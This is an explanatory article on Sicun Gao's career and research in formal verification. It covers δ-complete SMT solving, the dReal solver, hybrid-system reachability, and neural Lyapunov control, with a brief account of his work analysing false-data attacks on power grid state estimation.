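# Sicun Gao: career and research, from logic at Carnegie Mellon to learned control at UC San Diego

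## Training and academic posts, 2006 to 2026

Sicun Gao, who also goes by Sean, is a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who studies how to prove that a machine acting in the physical world will behave as its designers intend. His faculty profile, *Sicun Gao*, lists self-driving cars and cardiac pacemakers as examples. In his more recent research, the program that steers the machine is often a neural network, whose behaviour nobody programmed line by line. A proof, if one can be found, covers every situation the machine could face, including one that engineers might miss even after long testing.

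Gao trained as a logician. On his homepage, he describes his subject as practical algorithms for NP-hard search and optimization problems, for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. He also describes his work more colloquially as "dealing with the curse of dimensionality and finding needles in haystacks".

### Peking and Carnegie Mellon

Gao received two bachelor's degrees from Peking University in July 2006, one in logic and one in mathematics. He did his graduate work at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where he wrote a master's thesis in 2009. IEEE CEDA's *Sicun Gao* gives its title as *Counting Zeros in Finite Fields with Gröbner Bases*. A finite field is a number system with finitely many elements in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide; the smallest contains only 0 and 1. Counting zeros means finding how many solutions a set of polynomial equations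 has over such a field. If the field has q elements and the equations have n variables, trying every combination takes qⁿ attempts. A Gröbner basis is an equivalent set of polynomials in a standard form that makes the solutions easier to count. One adds the equation x^q − x = 0 for each variable, which every element of the field satisfies, and computes the basis. The number of solutions equals the number of monomials (products of variables) that no leading term of the basis divides.

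This work belongs to logic as well as algebra. Polynomials over the field of 0 and 1 can express "and", "or" and "not", so a method for counting their zeros also counts the ways of making a logical formula true. Gao returned to finite fields in a 2011 paper with André Platzer and Edmund Clarke on removing quantifiers ("for all", "there exists") from formulas over them. By then he had already begun working on the real numbers, where trying every value is impossible even in principle.

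He received his Ph.D. in Logic in October 2012, with Clarke and Jeremy Avigad as joint advisers. Clarke was one of the inventors of model checking and shared the 2007 Turing Award for it. In model checking, a system is described as a set of states with transitions between them, and an algorithm explores the reachable states to see whether any violate a stated requirement. This becomes difficult when there are many states. In *SMT Solving for Nonlinear Theories over the Reals*, a talk on joint work with Gao, Avigad and Soonho Kong, Clarke (2013) began with an earlier remedy, which was to encode whole sets of states as Boolean functions and store those functions as compact graphs called binary decision diagrams. Engineers could then check designs with hundreds of state variables, but the diagrams often grew too large, and finding a good ordering of the variables could require human help.

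Avigad works on proof theory, the mathematical study of proofs, and on using computers to check real mathematics. In the 2000s, he and his collaborators produced a machine-checked proof of the prime number theorem. The title of Gao's thesis, *Computable Analysis, Hybrid Automata, and Decision Procedures*, reflects both advisers' interests. Computable analysis, which is on the logician's side, is the theory of what a computer can do with real numbers when it has only approximations to them. The other committee members were Lenore Blum, who helped found a theory of computation over the reals, Randy Bryant, whose work made binary decision diagrams practical, and Jeannette Wing, a specialist in formal specification.

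### Why proofs about machines run into real arithmetic

Formal verification means proving that a mathematical model of a system has a stated property in every run the model allows, using an argument that a computer can carry out or check. The proof applies only to the model, so it doesn't account for friction if the model leaves friction out.

The model of a computer chip is finite, but the model of a machine that interacts with the physical world usually isn't, because physical quantities vary continuously. A system that combines this continuous change with software that switches between modes is called a hybrid system. Thomas Henzinger's *The Theory of Hybrid Automata* gives the example of a car engine, where a microprocessor (discrete) regulates the injection of fuel (continuous). A thermostat is a simpler example. With the heater off on a 5-degree day, a room that starts at temperature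 T₀ cools along the curve T(t) = 5 + (T₀ − 5)e^(−kt), where k depends on the insulation. When the temperature reaches a threshold, the heater turns on and the temperature follows a different curve.

The room can get too cold if there is a starting temperature, a length of time in each mode and a temperature at each switch that together describe a legal run ending below the limit. If no such numbers exist, the thermostat is safe, at least for runs with up to the chosen number of switches. Clarke's group used this kind of bounded question on much harder cases, and Gao, Kong and colleagues applied it to strongly nonlinear models from biomedicine and robotics in *δ-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (2014).

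The question "do such numbers exist?" is an instance of satisfiability modulo theories, or SMT. Monniaux (2016), in *A Survey of Satisfiability Modulo Theory*, defines SMT as testing the satisfiability of first-order formulas over linear arithmetic or some other theory. An example is the formula "x > 3 or y > 3, and x + y = 2, and both x and y are positive". In most SMT solvers, one component treats x > 3 and y > 3 as true-or-false statements and finds a combination that satisfies the "and"s and "or"s. A second, arithmetic component then checks whether any real numbers fit that combination. In this example, no real numbers fit any of the combinations, so the solver reports that the formula is unsatisfiable.

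The difficulty of the arithmetic depends on the functions in the formula. If they are all linear, the simplex method works well even on very large problems. If variables multiply each other, there is still an algorithm that always answers correctly, as Alfred Tarski proved in work from the 1930s and 1940s. But the number of steps the standard general method takes in the worst case grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables. If it takes 2^(2ⁿ) steps for n variables, four variables require about 65,000 steps and five require more than four billion.

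Sines and exponentials, which are common in physical models, make the problem harder. The equation sin(πx) = 0 holds exactly when x is a whole number, so formulas with sine can express any problem about whole-number solutions of polynomial equations. No algorithm solves all of those problems, so no algorithm can decide every formula over the reals that contains sine. Model checking for hybrid systems is also undecidable in general, as Doyen, Frehse and colleagues explain in a handbook chapter. Anyone who wants to verify a car's controller in this way therefore has to give something up, and Gao has spent much of his career working out what that should be.

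### The 2010 solver

Two years before the thesis, Gao worked on a more modest version of the problem with researchers at NEC Laboratories America in Princeton, including Malay Ganai, Franjo Ivančić and Aarti Gupta. Solvers of the time tended to treat linear and nonlinear constraints alike, even though the linear ones are easy to solve. The group studied whether a solver could use a suitable method for each kind and still give trustworthy answers.

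The group used interval constraint propagation (ICP) for the nonlinear part. Gao, Kong and Clarke later formalized ICP as a branch-and-prune method in *Proof Generation from Delta-Decisions* (2014). The solver keeps a box, which is a range of possible values for each variable. It uses interval arithmetic to remove parts of the box that cannot contain a solution. When it can remove no more, it splits the box and repeats the process on each piece. If it removes every piece, there is no solution.

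Gao, Ganai and colleagues (2010), in *Integrating ICP and LRA solvers for deciding nonlinear real arithmetic problems*, joined ICP to a solver for linear real arithmetic (the "LRA" of the title). The NEC researchers and Gao also patented the method, and Ganai, Gao and colleagues (2013), in *Integrating Interval Constraint Propagation with Nonlinear Real Arithmetic*, set out the steps:

1. A Boolean solver proposes which constraints should hold, and the procedure separates them into linear and nonlinear ones.
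2. The simplex method checks the linear constraints within the current bounds. If they conflict, the Boolean solver gets a new clause ruling out that proposal and tries another.
3. ICP searches for boxes that might satisfy the nonlinear constraints. If it finds none, the proposal fails in the same way.
4. The linear solver tests any box that ICP returns. The midpoint must satisfy the linear constraints, and it must also lie far enough inside the region they allow.
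5. If the box fails, the procedure passes the linear constraints responsible to ICP, which searches again with this extra information. The loop ends with a valid box or with none left.

A small example shows why the last step helps. Let x lie between 0 and 2 and y between 1 and 2, with y = x² and x + y ≤ 1.8. The linear solver finds no conflict, since x = 0, y = 1 satisfies the inequality. ICP also finds none, and might return a tiny box around the point x = 1.1, y = 1.21 on the curve. But those values add up to 2.31, so the box fails the linear test and ICP adds the inequality to its constraints. Since y is at least 1, x can now be at most 0.8, so x² is at most 0.64, which is below the smallest permitted y. The problem therefore has no solution. Neither solver had detected this alone, and ICP needed only one linear constraint to do so.

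Gao and his co-authors showed that the combination keeps the correctness guarantees of ICP, and in their experiments the separation improved efficiency. A group at RWTH Aachen used the design as the starting point for its own work. The *ICPModule* in version 24.02 of the Aachen solver, SMT-RAT, still combines ICP with linear solving, and it passes problems to other methods where ICP fails.

Those guarantees are one-sided. ICP proves that no solution exists when it reports so, but stopping with a very small box means only that it could not rule the box out at the requested precision. The true solution set may pass close by without entering the box. The 2010 method inherits this asymmetry. *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) built a general theory around it instead of treating it as a defect of one technique, and that theory became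 the core of the thesis.

### Postdoctoral years and two honours

Gao stayed in Carnegie Mellon's computer science department as a postdoctoral researcher from November 2012 to September 2014. The solver dReal, which implements the ideas in the thesis, first appeared in this period. At a formal methods conference in October 2013, Gao, Kong and Clarke (2013) used the example of a car performing a high-speed parking manoeuvre. They argued that a procedure able to decide rich enough formulas over the reals would solve many control-engineering problems, and could verify or even design safety-critical embedded systems.

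Gao's early work earned him two distinctions. In 2013 Carnegie Mellon's School of Computer Science gave his thesis an honorable mention in its distinguished doctoral dissertation award. In 2014 he received a silver medal in the Kurt Gödel Research Prize Fellowships, a worldwide competition for scholars aged 40 or under. According to the Kurt Gödel Society's *Kurt Gödel Research Prize Fellowship Competition Announcement* (2014), juries would pick four finalists in each of three fields (the logical foundations of mathematics, of computer science and of artificial intelligence). One winner per field would receive €100,000, and the other finalists, up to nine in all, would receive silver medals. Gao's medal therefore means that a jury of senior logicians or computer scientists shortlisted his proposal but he did not win the fellowship.

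### MIT and the power grid

From October 2014 to June 2017, Gao was a postdoctoral researcher at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL). In his papers from those years, he applied solvers to problems including automated planning, personalized therapy for prostate cancer and the driving plans of autonomous vehicles. In one of these papers, from 2015, Gao, Le Xie, Armando Solar-Lezama, Dimitrios Serpanos and Howard Shrobe studied whether an attacker who tampers with a power grid's meters can mislead its operators without setting off an alarm.

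Operators cannot directly measure the full state of a grid, meaning the voltage and phase angle at every node. In state estimation, they collect meter readings z and find the state x whose predicted readings h(x) are closest to z. If a large gap remains between z and h(x), they suspect bad data. This check catches faulty meters well enough, but a clever attacker can evade it. In the simplified "DC" model, h is linear, so h(x) = Hx for some matrix H. An attacker who wants to shift the operators' estimate by c adds Hc to the readings. The predicted readings also shift by exactly Hc, so the gap does not change and the check misses the attack.

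Real grids run on alternating current. In the AC model, h contains products of voltages with sines and cosines of phase-angle differences, so the attacker can no longer calculate the false data by multiplying by a matrix. The attacker must instead add h(x + c) − h(x), which depends on the state of the grid at that moment. Most attackers also can't reach every meter. The 2012 paper *Vulnerability Assessment of AC State Estimation With Respect to False Data Injection Cyber-Attacks* had used graph theory to work out how many measurements, and which ones, an attacker must alter to stay hidden with the least effort, and therefore which ones most need protection.

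Gao and his co-authors wanted to automate the analysis of AC state estimation for attackers under such constraints. For a given state x, an undetectable attack exists if there is some shift c, large enough to do harm, such that h(x + c) and h(x) agree on every meter the attacker cannot touch. Whether such a shift exists is a satisfiability question over the reals with sines and cosines, which suited Gao's background in logic. Numbers that satisfy the formula specify an attack. A proof that none exist would show that the grid is safe from such attacks, but only for the attacker and grid model that the formula describes.

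Xie and Solar-Lezama both kept writing papers with Gao after he left MIT. He joined UC San Diego as an assistant professor of computer science and engineering in July 2017. Two years later, he, Ya-Chien Chang and Nima Roohi published the work on neural Lyapunov control, which uses a solver to check what a neural network has learned. Gao became an associate professor in July 2023, and both his CV and UC San Diego's directory listed that rank in late May 2026.

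## The doctoral thesis and the dReal solver

No algorithm can decide every formula over the reals that contains sine, but a pocket calculator can compute a sine to several digits. Gao's thesis starts from this contrast. Numerical methods handle such functions easily, but their rounding errors could lead a solver to report that an unsafe system is safe. These errors can be large. While building dReal, Gao, Kong and Clarke found that a standard C library, when set to round upwards, gave the sine of −2.437592 as more than 10⁵³, a bug they reported in *Proof Generation from Delta-Decisions*.

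Other researchers had tried replacing the rounded arithmetic with exact arithmetic, or checking the answers afterwards. Both approaches give up much of the speed that makes numerical methods attractive. In their 2012 paper on satisfiability, Gao and colleagues changed the question so that a solver with a known limit on its errors could always answer it correctly.

### Two permitted answers

The user first chooses a positive number δ, the error they are willing to tolerate. The theory then puts every constraint in the form f(x) = 0. An inequality g(x) ≥ 0, for example, becomes g(x) − v = 0, where v is a new variable that cannot be negative. The δ-weakening of the formula replaces each f(x) = 0 with |f(x)| ≤ δ. A δ-complete decision procedure must return one of two answers:

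- "unsat", which means that the original formula has no solution;
- "δ-sat", which means that the δ-weakening has a solution.

Suppose δ = 0.001 and x lies between −1 and 1. The equation x² = −0.01 has no solution, and its two sides always differ by at least 0.01, which is more than δ, so the weakening has no solution either. The procedure must return "unsat". The equation x² = −0.0005 also has no solution, but at x = 0 the two sides differ by only 0.0005, which is within δ. Both answers are true, so the procedure may return either. The equation x² = 0.25 has the solution x = 0.5, so the procedure must return "δ-sat".

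The middle case makes the problem solvable because it lets a δ-complete procedure treat a number close enough to zero as zero. An exact procedure has to distinguish zero from every other number, however small.

### Why a finite grid is enough

In computable analysis, a real function is computable if a program can approximate its output to any requested precision, given good enough approximations of its input. Polynomials, exponentials, sines and the solutions of Lipschitz-continuous differential equations are all computable. In a Lipschitz-continuous equation, the rates of change at two states differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the states.

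On a bounded box, every computable function has a computable modulus of continuity. This is a rule that takes a tolerance for the output and gives a distance for the input, such that moving the input by less than that distance changes the output by less than the tolerance. Gao and colleagues used it to prove that the bounded problem is decidable. For a set of equations that must all hold, the procedure runs as follows:

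1. Use the modulus to find a spacing ε such that moving by less than ε changes each f by less than δ/4.
2. Cover the box with a grid of that spacing and calculate each f at every grid point, with an error below δ/8.
3. If all the calculated values at some point are smaller than δ/2 in size, return "δ-sat". The true values there are below 5δ/8, so the point satisfies the weakening.
4. Otherwise return "unsat". At every grid point, some f has a true size of at least 3δ/8. Between grid points it can fall by less than δ/4, so it stays above δ/8 and never reaches zero.

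In the example, x² changes at most twice as fast as x, so a spacing of 0.000125 is fine enough and the grid has 16,001 points. For x² = −0.01, every calculated value is far above δ/2, so the answer is "unsat". For x² = −0.0005, the true value at x = 0 is exactly δ/2, so the answer can depend on rounding, and either answer is correct.

This procedure is impractical for large problems, since a grid with six variables and the same spacing would have more than 10²⁵ points. But the proof also shows that the problem is in the class NP if the formula contains only functions such as polynomials, exponentials and sines, with a limit on how deeply they are nested, because a computer that guessed the right grid point could check it quickly. Boolean satisfiability can be translated into the problem, which makes it NP-complete. Adding Lipschitz-continuous differential equations makes it PSPACE-complete,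 or as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Clarke presented NP-completeness as good news, since modern solvers often handle NP-complete problems in practice and the exact version of this one is undecidable.

In *δ-Decidability over the Reals* (2012), Gao, Avigad and Clarke extended the decidability result to bounded formulas with any mixture of "for all" and "there exists". They also showed that the theorem needs both the tolerance and the bounds on the variables if arbitrary computable functions are allowed. Part of their argument uses a computable number a that is zero exactly when a given program runs forever. With no bound on x, the equation ax = 1 has a solution exactly when the program stops, and no algorithm can decide that for every program. The tolerance doesn't help, because even when a is tiny, ax reaches 1 if x is large enough.

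### Pruning without losing solutions

dReal replaces the grid with interval constraint propagation (ICP), the search by shrinking and splitting boxes that Gao had used in 2010. Take the constraint x − y² = 0, with x between 1 and 2 and y between 0 and 4. If y is between 2 and 4, then y² is between 4 and 16, and x − y² is between −15 and −2. That range excludes zero, so the solver can prune y to the interval from 0 to 2 in one step.

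When pruning can't shrink a surviving box any further, the solver splits the box if some function could still vary by δ or more within it. If every function varies by less than δ, the solver stops and returns "δ-sat". It returns "unsat" when no boxes are left.

Gao and colleagues identified three conditions that pruning must meet for the answers to be δ-complete, and gave an example of what goes wrong without each:

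- Pruning must never enlarge a box. Otherwise the search may never end.
- Any box that survives must still appear, by interval arithmetic, to allow f = 0. Otherwise a solver could prune the interval from −1 to 1 down to the single point 1 and report a solution of x² + 1 = 0, although the left side equals 2 there.
- Pruning must never discard a true solution. Otherwise a solver could empty every box and always return "unsat".

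These conditions leave a gap, because interval arithmetic can overestimate. It gives x − x a range from −1 to 1 when x lies between 0 and 1, although the difference is always zero. A box can therefore seem to allow a solution when the function is nowhere near zero. In *Satisfiability Modulo ODEs* (2019, first version 2013), Gao, Kong and Clarke added the requirement that the calculated range shrink with the box, at least until it is narrower than δ. They credited Andreas Eggers and Martin Fränzle, who had built a rival solver, with pointing out the technical difficulties that led to this change.

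### Differential equations and the heart model

Most differential equations in realistic models have no solution that can be written as a formula, but the solver doesn't need one. Gao and colleagues treated a differential equation as a constraint linking the starting state, the elapsed time and the final state. If the solver has ranges for two of these, it can narrow the range of the third.

In the thermostat example, suppose it is 5 degrees outside and the room cools according to T(t) = 5 + (T₀ − 5)e^(−0.1t), with t in hours. The solver is given only that the room starts between 15 and 25 degrees and ends between 10 and 12 within five hours.

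- Forward pruning follows the equation from the start. Even a room that begins at 15 degrees is still at about 11.1 after five hours, so the final temperature must be between 11.1 and 12.
- Time pruning removes durations that cannot connect the two ranges. Cooling from 15 to 12 degrees takes about 3.6 hours, so shorter times drop out.
- Backward pruning runs the equation in reverse. A room that ends at 12 degrees or less after at most five hours cannot have started above about 16.5.

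The solver repeats the three steps until the ranges stop changing. dReal uses the CAPD package to calculate the enclosures of the trajectories, opensmt for the Boolean search, and realpaver for ICP.

The 2013 experiments tested this method on formulas describing hybrid systems over a fixed number of jumps between modes. The hardest was a model of atrial fibrillation, a disorder of the heart's rhythm. According to Clarke, the model's unsafe states correspond to heart cells losing their excitability, after which the electrical wave can rotate and break up into disordered spirals.

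| Model | Jumps | Equations | Variables | δ | Answer | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation | 3 | 20 | 44 | 0.001 | δ-sat | 43 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 31 | 160 | 352 | 0.001 | δ-sat | 8,486 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 55 | 280 | 616 | 0.001 | δ-sat | 19,990 |
| Prostate cancer treatment | 2 | 15 | 36 | 0.002 | δ-sat | 363 |
| Electronic oscillator | 11 | 72 | 168 | 0.01 | unsat | 8 |
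| Bouncing ball with drag | 40 | 82 | 246 | 0.001 | unsat | 0.3 |

The largest run took about five and a half hours. Its 280 equations consist of five equations repeated for each of the 56 stretches between jumps. The problem is still large and nonlinear, and Clarke said that no existing formal tool could analyse the model. But every 2013 run on the heart model ended in "δ-sat", meaning that the solver had found a possible path to the target states and had not proved that the heart would avoid them. The paper compared the computed path for the 23-jump version with data from an experimental simulation, and reported that the simulation could confirm such paths.

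A year later, Gao and colleagues presented dReach, a tool that translates a description of a hybrid system into formulas for dReal. On the same type of computer, the heart model with 23 jumps took 135 seconds, down from 4,528 in the earlier paper. They also obtained "unsat" for some questions about the heart, though only with three jumps, and solved quadcopter problems with 68 equations in under 15 seconds.

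However, the number of equations is a poor guide to difficulty. The same paper describes a three-variable system that another tool, Flow*, handled efficiently but on which dReach did not finish in a reasonable time. dReach struggled because CAPD's enclosures of the trajectories grew too large. According to the paper, other packages could replace CAPD.

### Lemmas from the Kepler conjecture

The Kepler conjecture states that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales proved it with heavy use of computers, then started the Flyspeck project to produce a proof that a machine could check in full. The project had to prove hundreds of inequalities, many of them with square roots and inverse trigonometric functions. A solver can prove such an inequality by searching for numbers that violate it. If it returns "unsat", no such numbers exist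 and the inequality holds.

An "unsat" answer matters more in this use, because a mathematician wants a proof and has no reason to trust the solver's arithmetic. *Proof Generation from Delta-Decisions* therefore turned the solver's search into a proof tree. Each branch records how the solver divided a box, and each leaf contains a simple claim about a small box. One such claim is that y cannot equal x² if x is between 1.7 and 2 and y is between 1 and 2. A separate checker confirms this by calculating that y − x² lies between −3 and −0.89. If the checker cannot confirm a leaf, it splits the box and calls the solver for a more detailed proof.

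With δ = 0.001 and a limit of five minutes per formula, dReal returned "unsat" for 107 of 916 formulas. The checker validated the proofs for 72 of them. The rest typically had very long proofs or produced too many smaller problems for the checker to finish. One validated proof ran to more than two million lines and took 204 seconds to check, although dReal had solved the inequality in under two seconds.

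These figures look much worse than the one in Clarke's 2013 talk, where he said dReal solved over 95% of about 1,000 Kepler formulas. Clarke may have counted "δ-sat" answers as solved. That would be fair for a test of speed, but a "δ-sat" answer doesn't prove a lemma.

The checked proofs also depend on the checker itself, a separate program outside the standard proof assistants that validated the leaves by numerical calculation. Platzer and Qian (2025), in *Approximate Axiomatization for Differentially-Defined Functions*, criticized this approach because each function needs its own axioms, which outside algorithms must validate. They instead define functions such as sine by differential equations and derive the numerical facts from one finite list of axioms. They prove that this is possible in principle but do not test it on the Kepler formulas.

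### Is a nearly unsafe system unsafe?

For safety problems, Gao and colleagues argued that "δ-sat" is useful even when it is a false alarm. If a tiny perturbation would make a system unsafe, they wrote, "it can hardly be regarded as safe in practice". Physical parts vary and sensors are imprecise, so an engineer should want a margin of safety. An exact solver would pass a system that avoids disaster by a billionth of a metre. A δ-complete solver may flag that system, but it never passes an unsafe one.

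The argument is strong if δ matches a disturbance that could really occur, but nothing in the definition ensures this. Gao and colleagues themselves stressed that the perturbation is syntactic, meaning that it applies to the way the formula is written and only indirectly to the system's motion. For example, x² = −0.0005 has no solutions, and multiplying both sides by 1,000 doesn't change that. But the two sides then differ by at least 0.5, so "unsat" becomes the only permitted answer. A change of units can have the same effect.

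Some of the perturbations are also physically impossible. In the weakened model of a bouncing ball, the ball's height may shift by up to δ at the instant of a bounce, without any cause. A path with 55 jumps could include 55 such shifts. An engineer who gets "δ-sat" therefore knows that either the system is unsafe or some altered version of the formula describes an unsafe one. The engineer can investigate whether the altered version is realistic by simulating the path or rerunning the solver with a smaller δ.

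A smaller δ doesn't always give a conclusive answer. To prove that x² is never negative, a solver looks for an x with x² < 0. None exists, but x = 0 comes within any tolerance, so the solver may still answer "δ-sat" however small δ is. Gao and colleagues accepted that the robustness argument does not carry over to theorem proving, where a statement can be true even if a slight change to it would make it false.

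"Unsat" is the stronger answer, but it applies only to the cases the formula describes. Every variable must have bounds, and a proof for 55 jumps doesn't cover a 56th. One way to remove the limit on jumps is to propose an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, survives every step and rules out the unsafe states. If the solver finds no violation of these requirements, the system is safe for any number of steps. Someone must first come up with the invariant, and Gao's later work uses neural networks for a similar task, with dReal searching for their mistakes.

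The other limit is running time, which in the worst case grows exponentially with the size of the problem, the precision and the size of the domain. The way a user writes the problem can matter just as much. Bae, Kong and Gao (2015), in *SMT Encoding of Hybrid Systems in dReal*, examined two connected water tanks, each with a pump that is on or off. The standard encoding lists every combination of modes, so its size multiplies with each added component. It took 22,688 seconds on this small example, while an encoding that described each tank separately took 8 seconds.

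### Earlier work and the tool today

The idea that tolerance makes verification easier is older than the thesis. Gao and colleagues credit Fränzle with one of the first demonstrations, a 1999 result for hybrid systems built from polynomials. In 2002, Stefan Ratschan studied which logical formulas keep their truth value when their numbers change slightly. Ratschan, Peter Franek and Piotr Zgliczynski then gave a procedure for equations with a large class of smooth functions, but it could run forever on inputs where a slight change would alter the answer. The δ-complete version always stops, because it may return either answer in those cases. Gao and colleagues also covered a wider class of functions, allowed quantifiers and worked out the complexity.

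On the practical side, Eggers, Fränzle and Christian Herde had combined Boolean search with differential equations in 2008. dReal's pruning steps strengthen and formalize theirs. Gao and his co-authors added a single standard of correctness for such tools and a solver that met it on larger problems.

Soonho Kong, then at Carnegie Mellon, worked on much of the software. Kong co-wrote the 2013 papers on dReal and on differential equations, and was the first author of the dReach tool paper and a technical report on the C library's errors. The US National Science Foundation supported this research through an award to Clarke that ran from October 2013 to September 2016, according to CPS-VO's *Rigorous Integration of Decision Procedures and Numerical Algorithms*.

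There is little evidence that the solver has been used outside research. Clarke listed the Kepler proof, cancer treatment models and autonomous vehicles as applications, but these were the group's own projects. The heart and cancer studies analysed published models and reported no use in a clinic. General Motors helped fund the 2012 theory, which shows that it was interested but not that it used the solver on its cars.

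In tutorial slides, Zufferey (2016) listed better search heuristics, formulas that mix "there exists" with "for all", and more parallel computation as the next steps for dReal. Gao and his students later worked on the first two. The software seems to have changed little in recent years. In May 2026, the installation instructions in its public repository covered no versions newer than Ubuntu 22.04 and macOS 13, both released in 2022. The package listing *SMT Solver for Nonlinear Theories of Reals* showed version 4.21.6.2 in March 2026, which appears to date from June 2021. Anyone can install and modify dReal under its open-source licence.

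## Learned controllers with checkable certificates

For a machine under automatic control, dReal usually checks a certificate that someone has proposed. A certificate is a function that, if it meets certain conditions, proves the machine is stable or safe. Gao's best-known work since 2018 is on finding certificates automatically, and finding the controller at the same time.

### Lyapunov and barrier functions

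A pendulum with friction keeps losing energy, so one can predict that it will come to rest without solving its equations of motion. A Lyapunov function V generalizes this argument. Suppose the state x of a machine changes at the rate x′ = f(x, u), where the controller chooses the input u by looking at x. Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, a survey of the field, give the conditions under which V proves that the machine settles at a target state:

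- V is zero at the target.
- V is positive at every other state.
- V falls along every trajectory, so its rate of change V′ is negative everywhere except at the target.

The chain rule gives V′ from the slope of V and the model f, without computing a trajectory. If V never rises but does not always fall, the machine stays near the target but may not reach it.

Since V cannot rise, a machine that starts with V at most some value c keeps V at most c. If the set of all states where V is at most c lies inside the region where the conditions hold, every trajectory that starts in that set ends at the target. Engineers call the set of such starting states a region of attraction, and a larger one lets the machine recover from larger disturbances.

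A barrier function h proves safety and needs no target. It is at most zero at every permitted starting state, positive at every unsafe state, and satisfies h′ ≤ −γh for some positive number γ. Where h is zero, h′ cannot be positive, so the machine cannot cross into the unsafe states.

Without control, the one-variable system x′ = x + u moves away from zero exponentially. The controller u = −2x changes the equation to x′ = −x. With V = x², the chain rule gives V′ = 2x · x′ = −2x², which is negative everywhere except at zero.

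To check this on the range 0.1 ≤ |x| ≤ 1, a solver searches for a violation, which would be an x in the range with x² ≤ 0 or −2x² ≥ 0. With δ = 0.001, the solver could correctly answer "δ-sat" only if some x satisfied the weakened query, x² ≤ 0.001 or 2x² ≤ 0.001. But x² is at least 0.01 on this range, and at least 0.0098 even if the weakening also moves the lower bound on |x| to 0.099. A δ-complete solver must therefore return "unsat", which proves that V meets its conditions on the whole range.

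The proof depends on leaving out the states near zero, where the solver could raise a false alarm however small δ is.

### From checking certificates to finding them

Finding a Lyapunov function is a harder logical problem than checking one. It requires determining whether there exist coefficients for V such that the conditions hold for all states. Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao (2018) extended dReal to formulas of this kind in *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals*. Their procedure keeps a box of possible coefficients, searches for a state at which the conditions fail, uses that state to remove coefficients from the box, and repeats.

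Because of numerical error, the solver in this loop could return a state that only nearly violates the conditions. Such a state might rule out no coefficients, and the procedure could then accept bad ones. Kong and colleagues therefore made the search require a violation of at least ε and allowed it a smaller error δ′, so that every counterexample is real. They also required ε to be smaller than the overall tolerance δ, and proved that the whole procedure is then δ-complete.

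For a damped pendulum, the solver took 44 seconds to find V = 35.69x₁² + 40.68x₁x₂ + 84.39x₂², where x₁ is the angle and x₂ the angular velocity. It took 27 seconds on a damped oscillator whose stiffness, 2 + sin t, varies with time. But the oscillator formula covered only times from 0.1 to 1, and the function the solver found fails soon afterwards. At t = π/2, in the state x₁ = 0.4, x₂ = −0.76, that function is rising at a rate of about 0.87.

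The states near the target still needed a separate theory, because the standard conditions require V to be exactly zero at the target and strictly positive around it. In 2019 Gao and his collaborators proposed proof rules that tolerate numerical error. These rules prove that the machine stays within a small distance of the target, rather than that it settles exactly there.

To apply the rules to the example above, we can use an outer ball of radius 0.1 and an inner ball of radius 0.05, both centered at zero. V is at least 0.01 outside the outer ball and at most 0.0025 inside the inner ball, and V′ is at most −0.005 outside the inner ball. The system cannot move from the inner ball to outside the outer one, because V would have to rise from at most 0.0025 to at least 0.01 in a region where it only decreases. Every inequality has some slack, so a small error cannot make it false. For any function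 that meets the new conditions, a δ-complete solver can confirm them if δ is small enough.

The group wrote similar rules for barrier functions and used dReal to verify a barrier function for a car-engine model with four state variables. The candidate functions were polynomials, and most came from a separate simulation-based technique. The approach still lacked a good source of candidates.

### Neural Lyapunov Control

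*Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2020), first presented in 2019, used a neural network as that source. A learner proposes a controller and a function V, and a falsifier, dReal, searches for states where V breaks its conditions.

In the experiments, V was a network with two layers of tanh units, which are smooth, so V′ exists everywhere. The controller was nearly always linear, meaning u was a weighted sum of the state variables. V started with random weights, but the controller started as a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) because training rarely succeeded from a random one. LQR is a standard method that treats the machine as linear near the target and computes the best linear controller for that approximation.

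The learner adjusts both parts by gradient descent to reduce a loss called the Lyapunov risk, calculated at N sampled states:

L = (1/N) Σ [max(0, −V(xᵢ)) + max(0, V′(xᵢ))] + V(0)²

Each term measures how much V violates one condition. In the one-variable example with u = −2x, every term is zero. With no control, V′ would be 2x², so a sample at x = 0.5 would add 0.5 to the sum.

A loss of zero proves nothing on its own. The useless function V = 0 also scores zero, and a better one may still fail between the samples. The falsifier deals with both cases in the following loop:

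1. The learner trains on 500 or 1,000 random states.
2. dReal searches the region, except for a small ball around the target, for a state with V ≤ 0 or V′ ≥ 0.
3. If dReal answers "δ-sat", the program adds the states it found to the training set, and the learner tries again.
4. If dReal answers "unsat", the conditions hold at every state searched and the loop stops.

A false alarm takes extra time but cannot corrupt the result, since it only gives the learner one more state to train on. δ-completeness rules out missed violations, which would be serious.

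| Problem | State variables | Learning (s) | Falsifier (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 25.5 | 0.6 |
| Vehicle following a circular path | 2 | 36.3 | 0.2 |
| Ducted fan, a hovering aircraft | 6 | 1,455 | 51 |
| Balancing robot with two links | 4 | 6,000 | 458 |

Chang and colleagues reported regions of attraction 300% to 600% larger than those from LQR. They also compared their method with sum-of-squares programming, which approximates the machine's dynamics with polynomials and looks for a polynomial V that is a sum of squares and so cannot be negative. On the pendulum, the sum-of-squares region was an ellipse with diameters of 1.75 and 1.2, and the LQR region was 6 by 0.1. The neural function met its conditions everywhere in the disc of radius 6 that dReal checked. The region of attraction is smaller than that disc, because it is the set enclosed by a level curve of V that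 fits inside it.

The pendulum was the only problem on which the sum-of-squares function passed dReal's full check, yet many trajectories in the simulations left the function's region. No trajectory can leave such a region under the controller that the function certifies, so either the simulations used a different controller or something was wrong with the region.

### What the proof covers

Like dReal's other proofs, the guarantee holds only for a known model and a bounded region. For the two-link robot, that region had a radius of 0.5.

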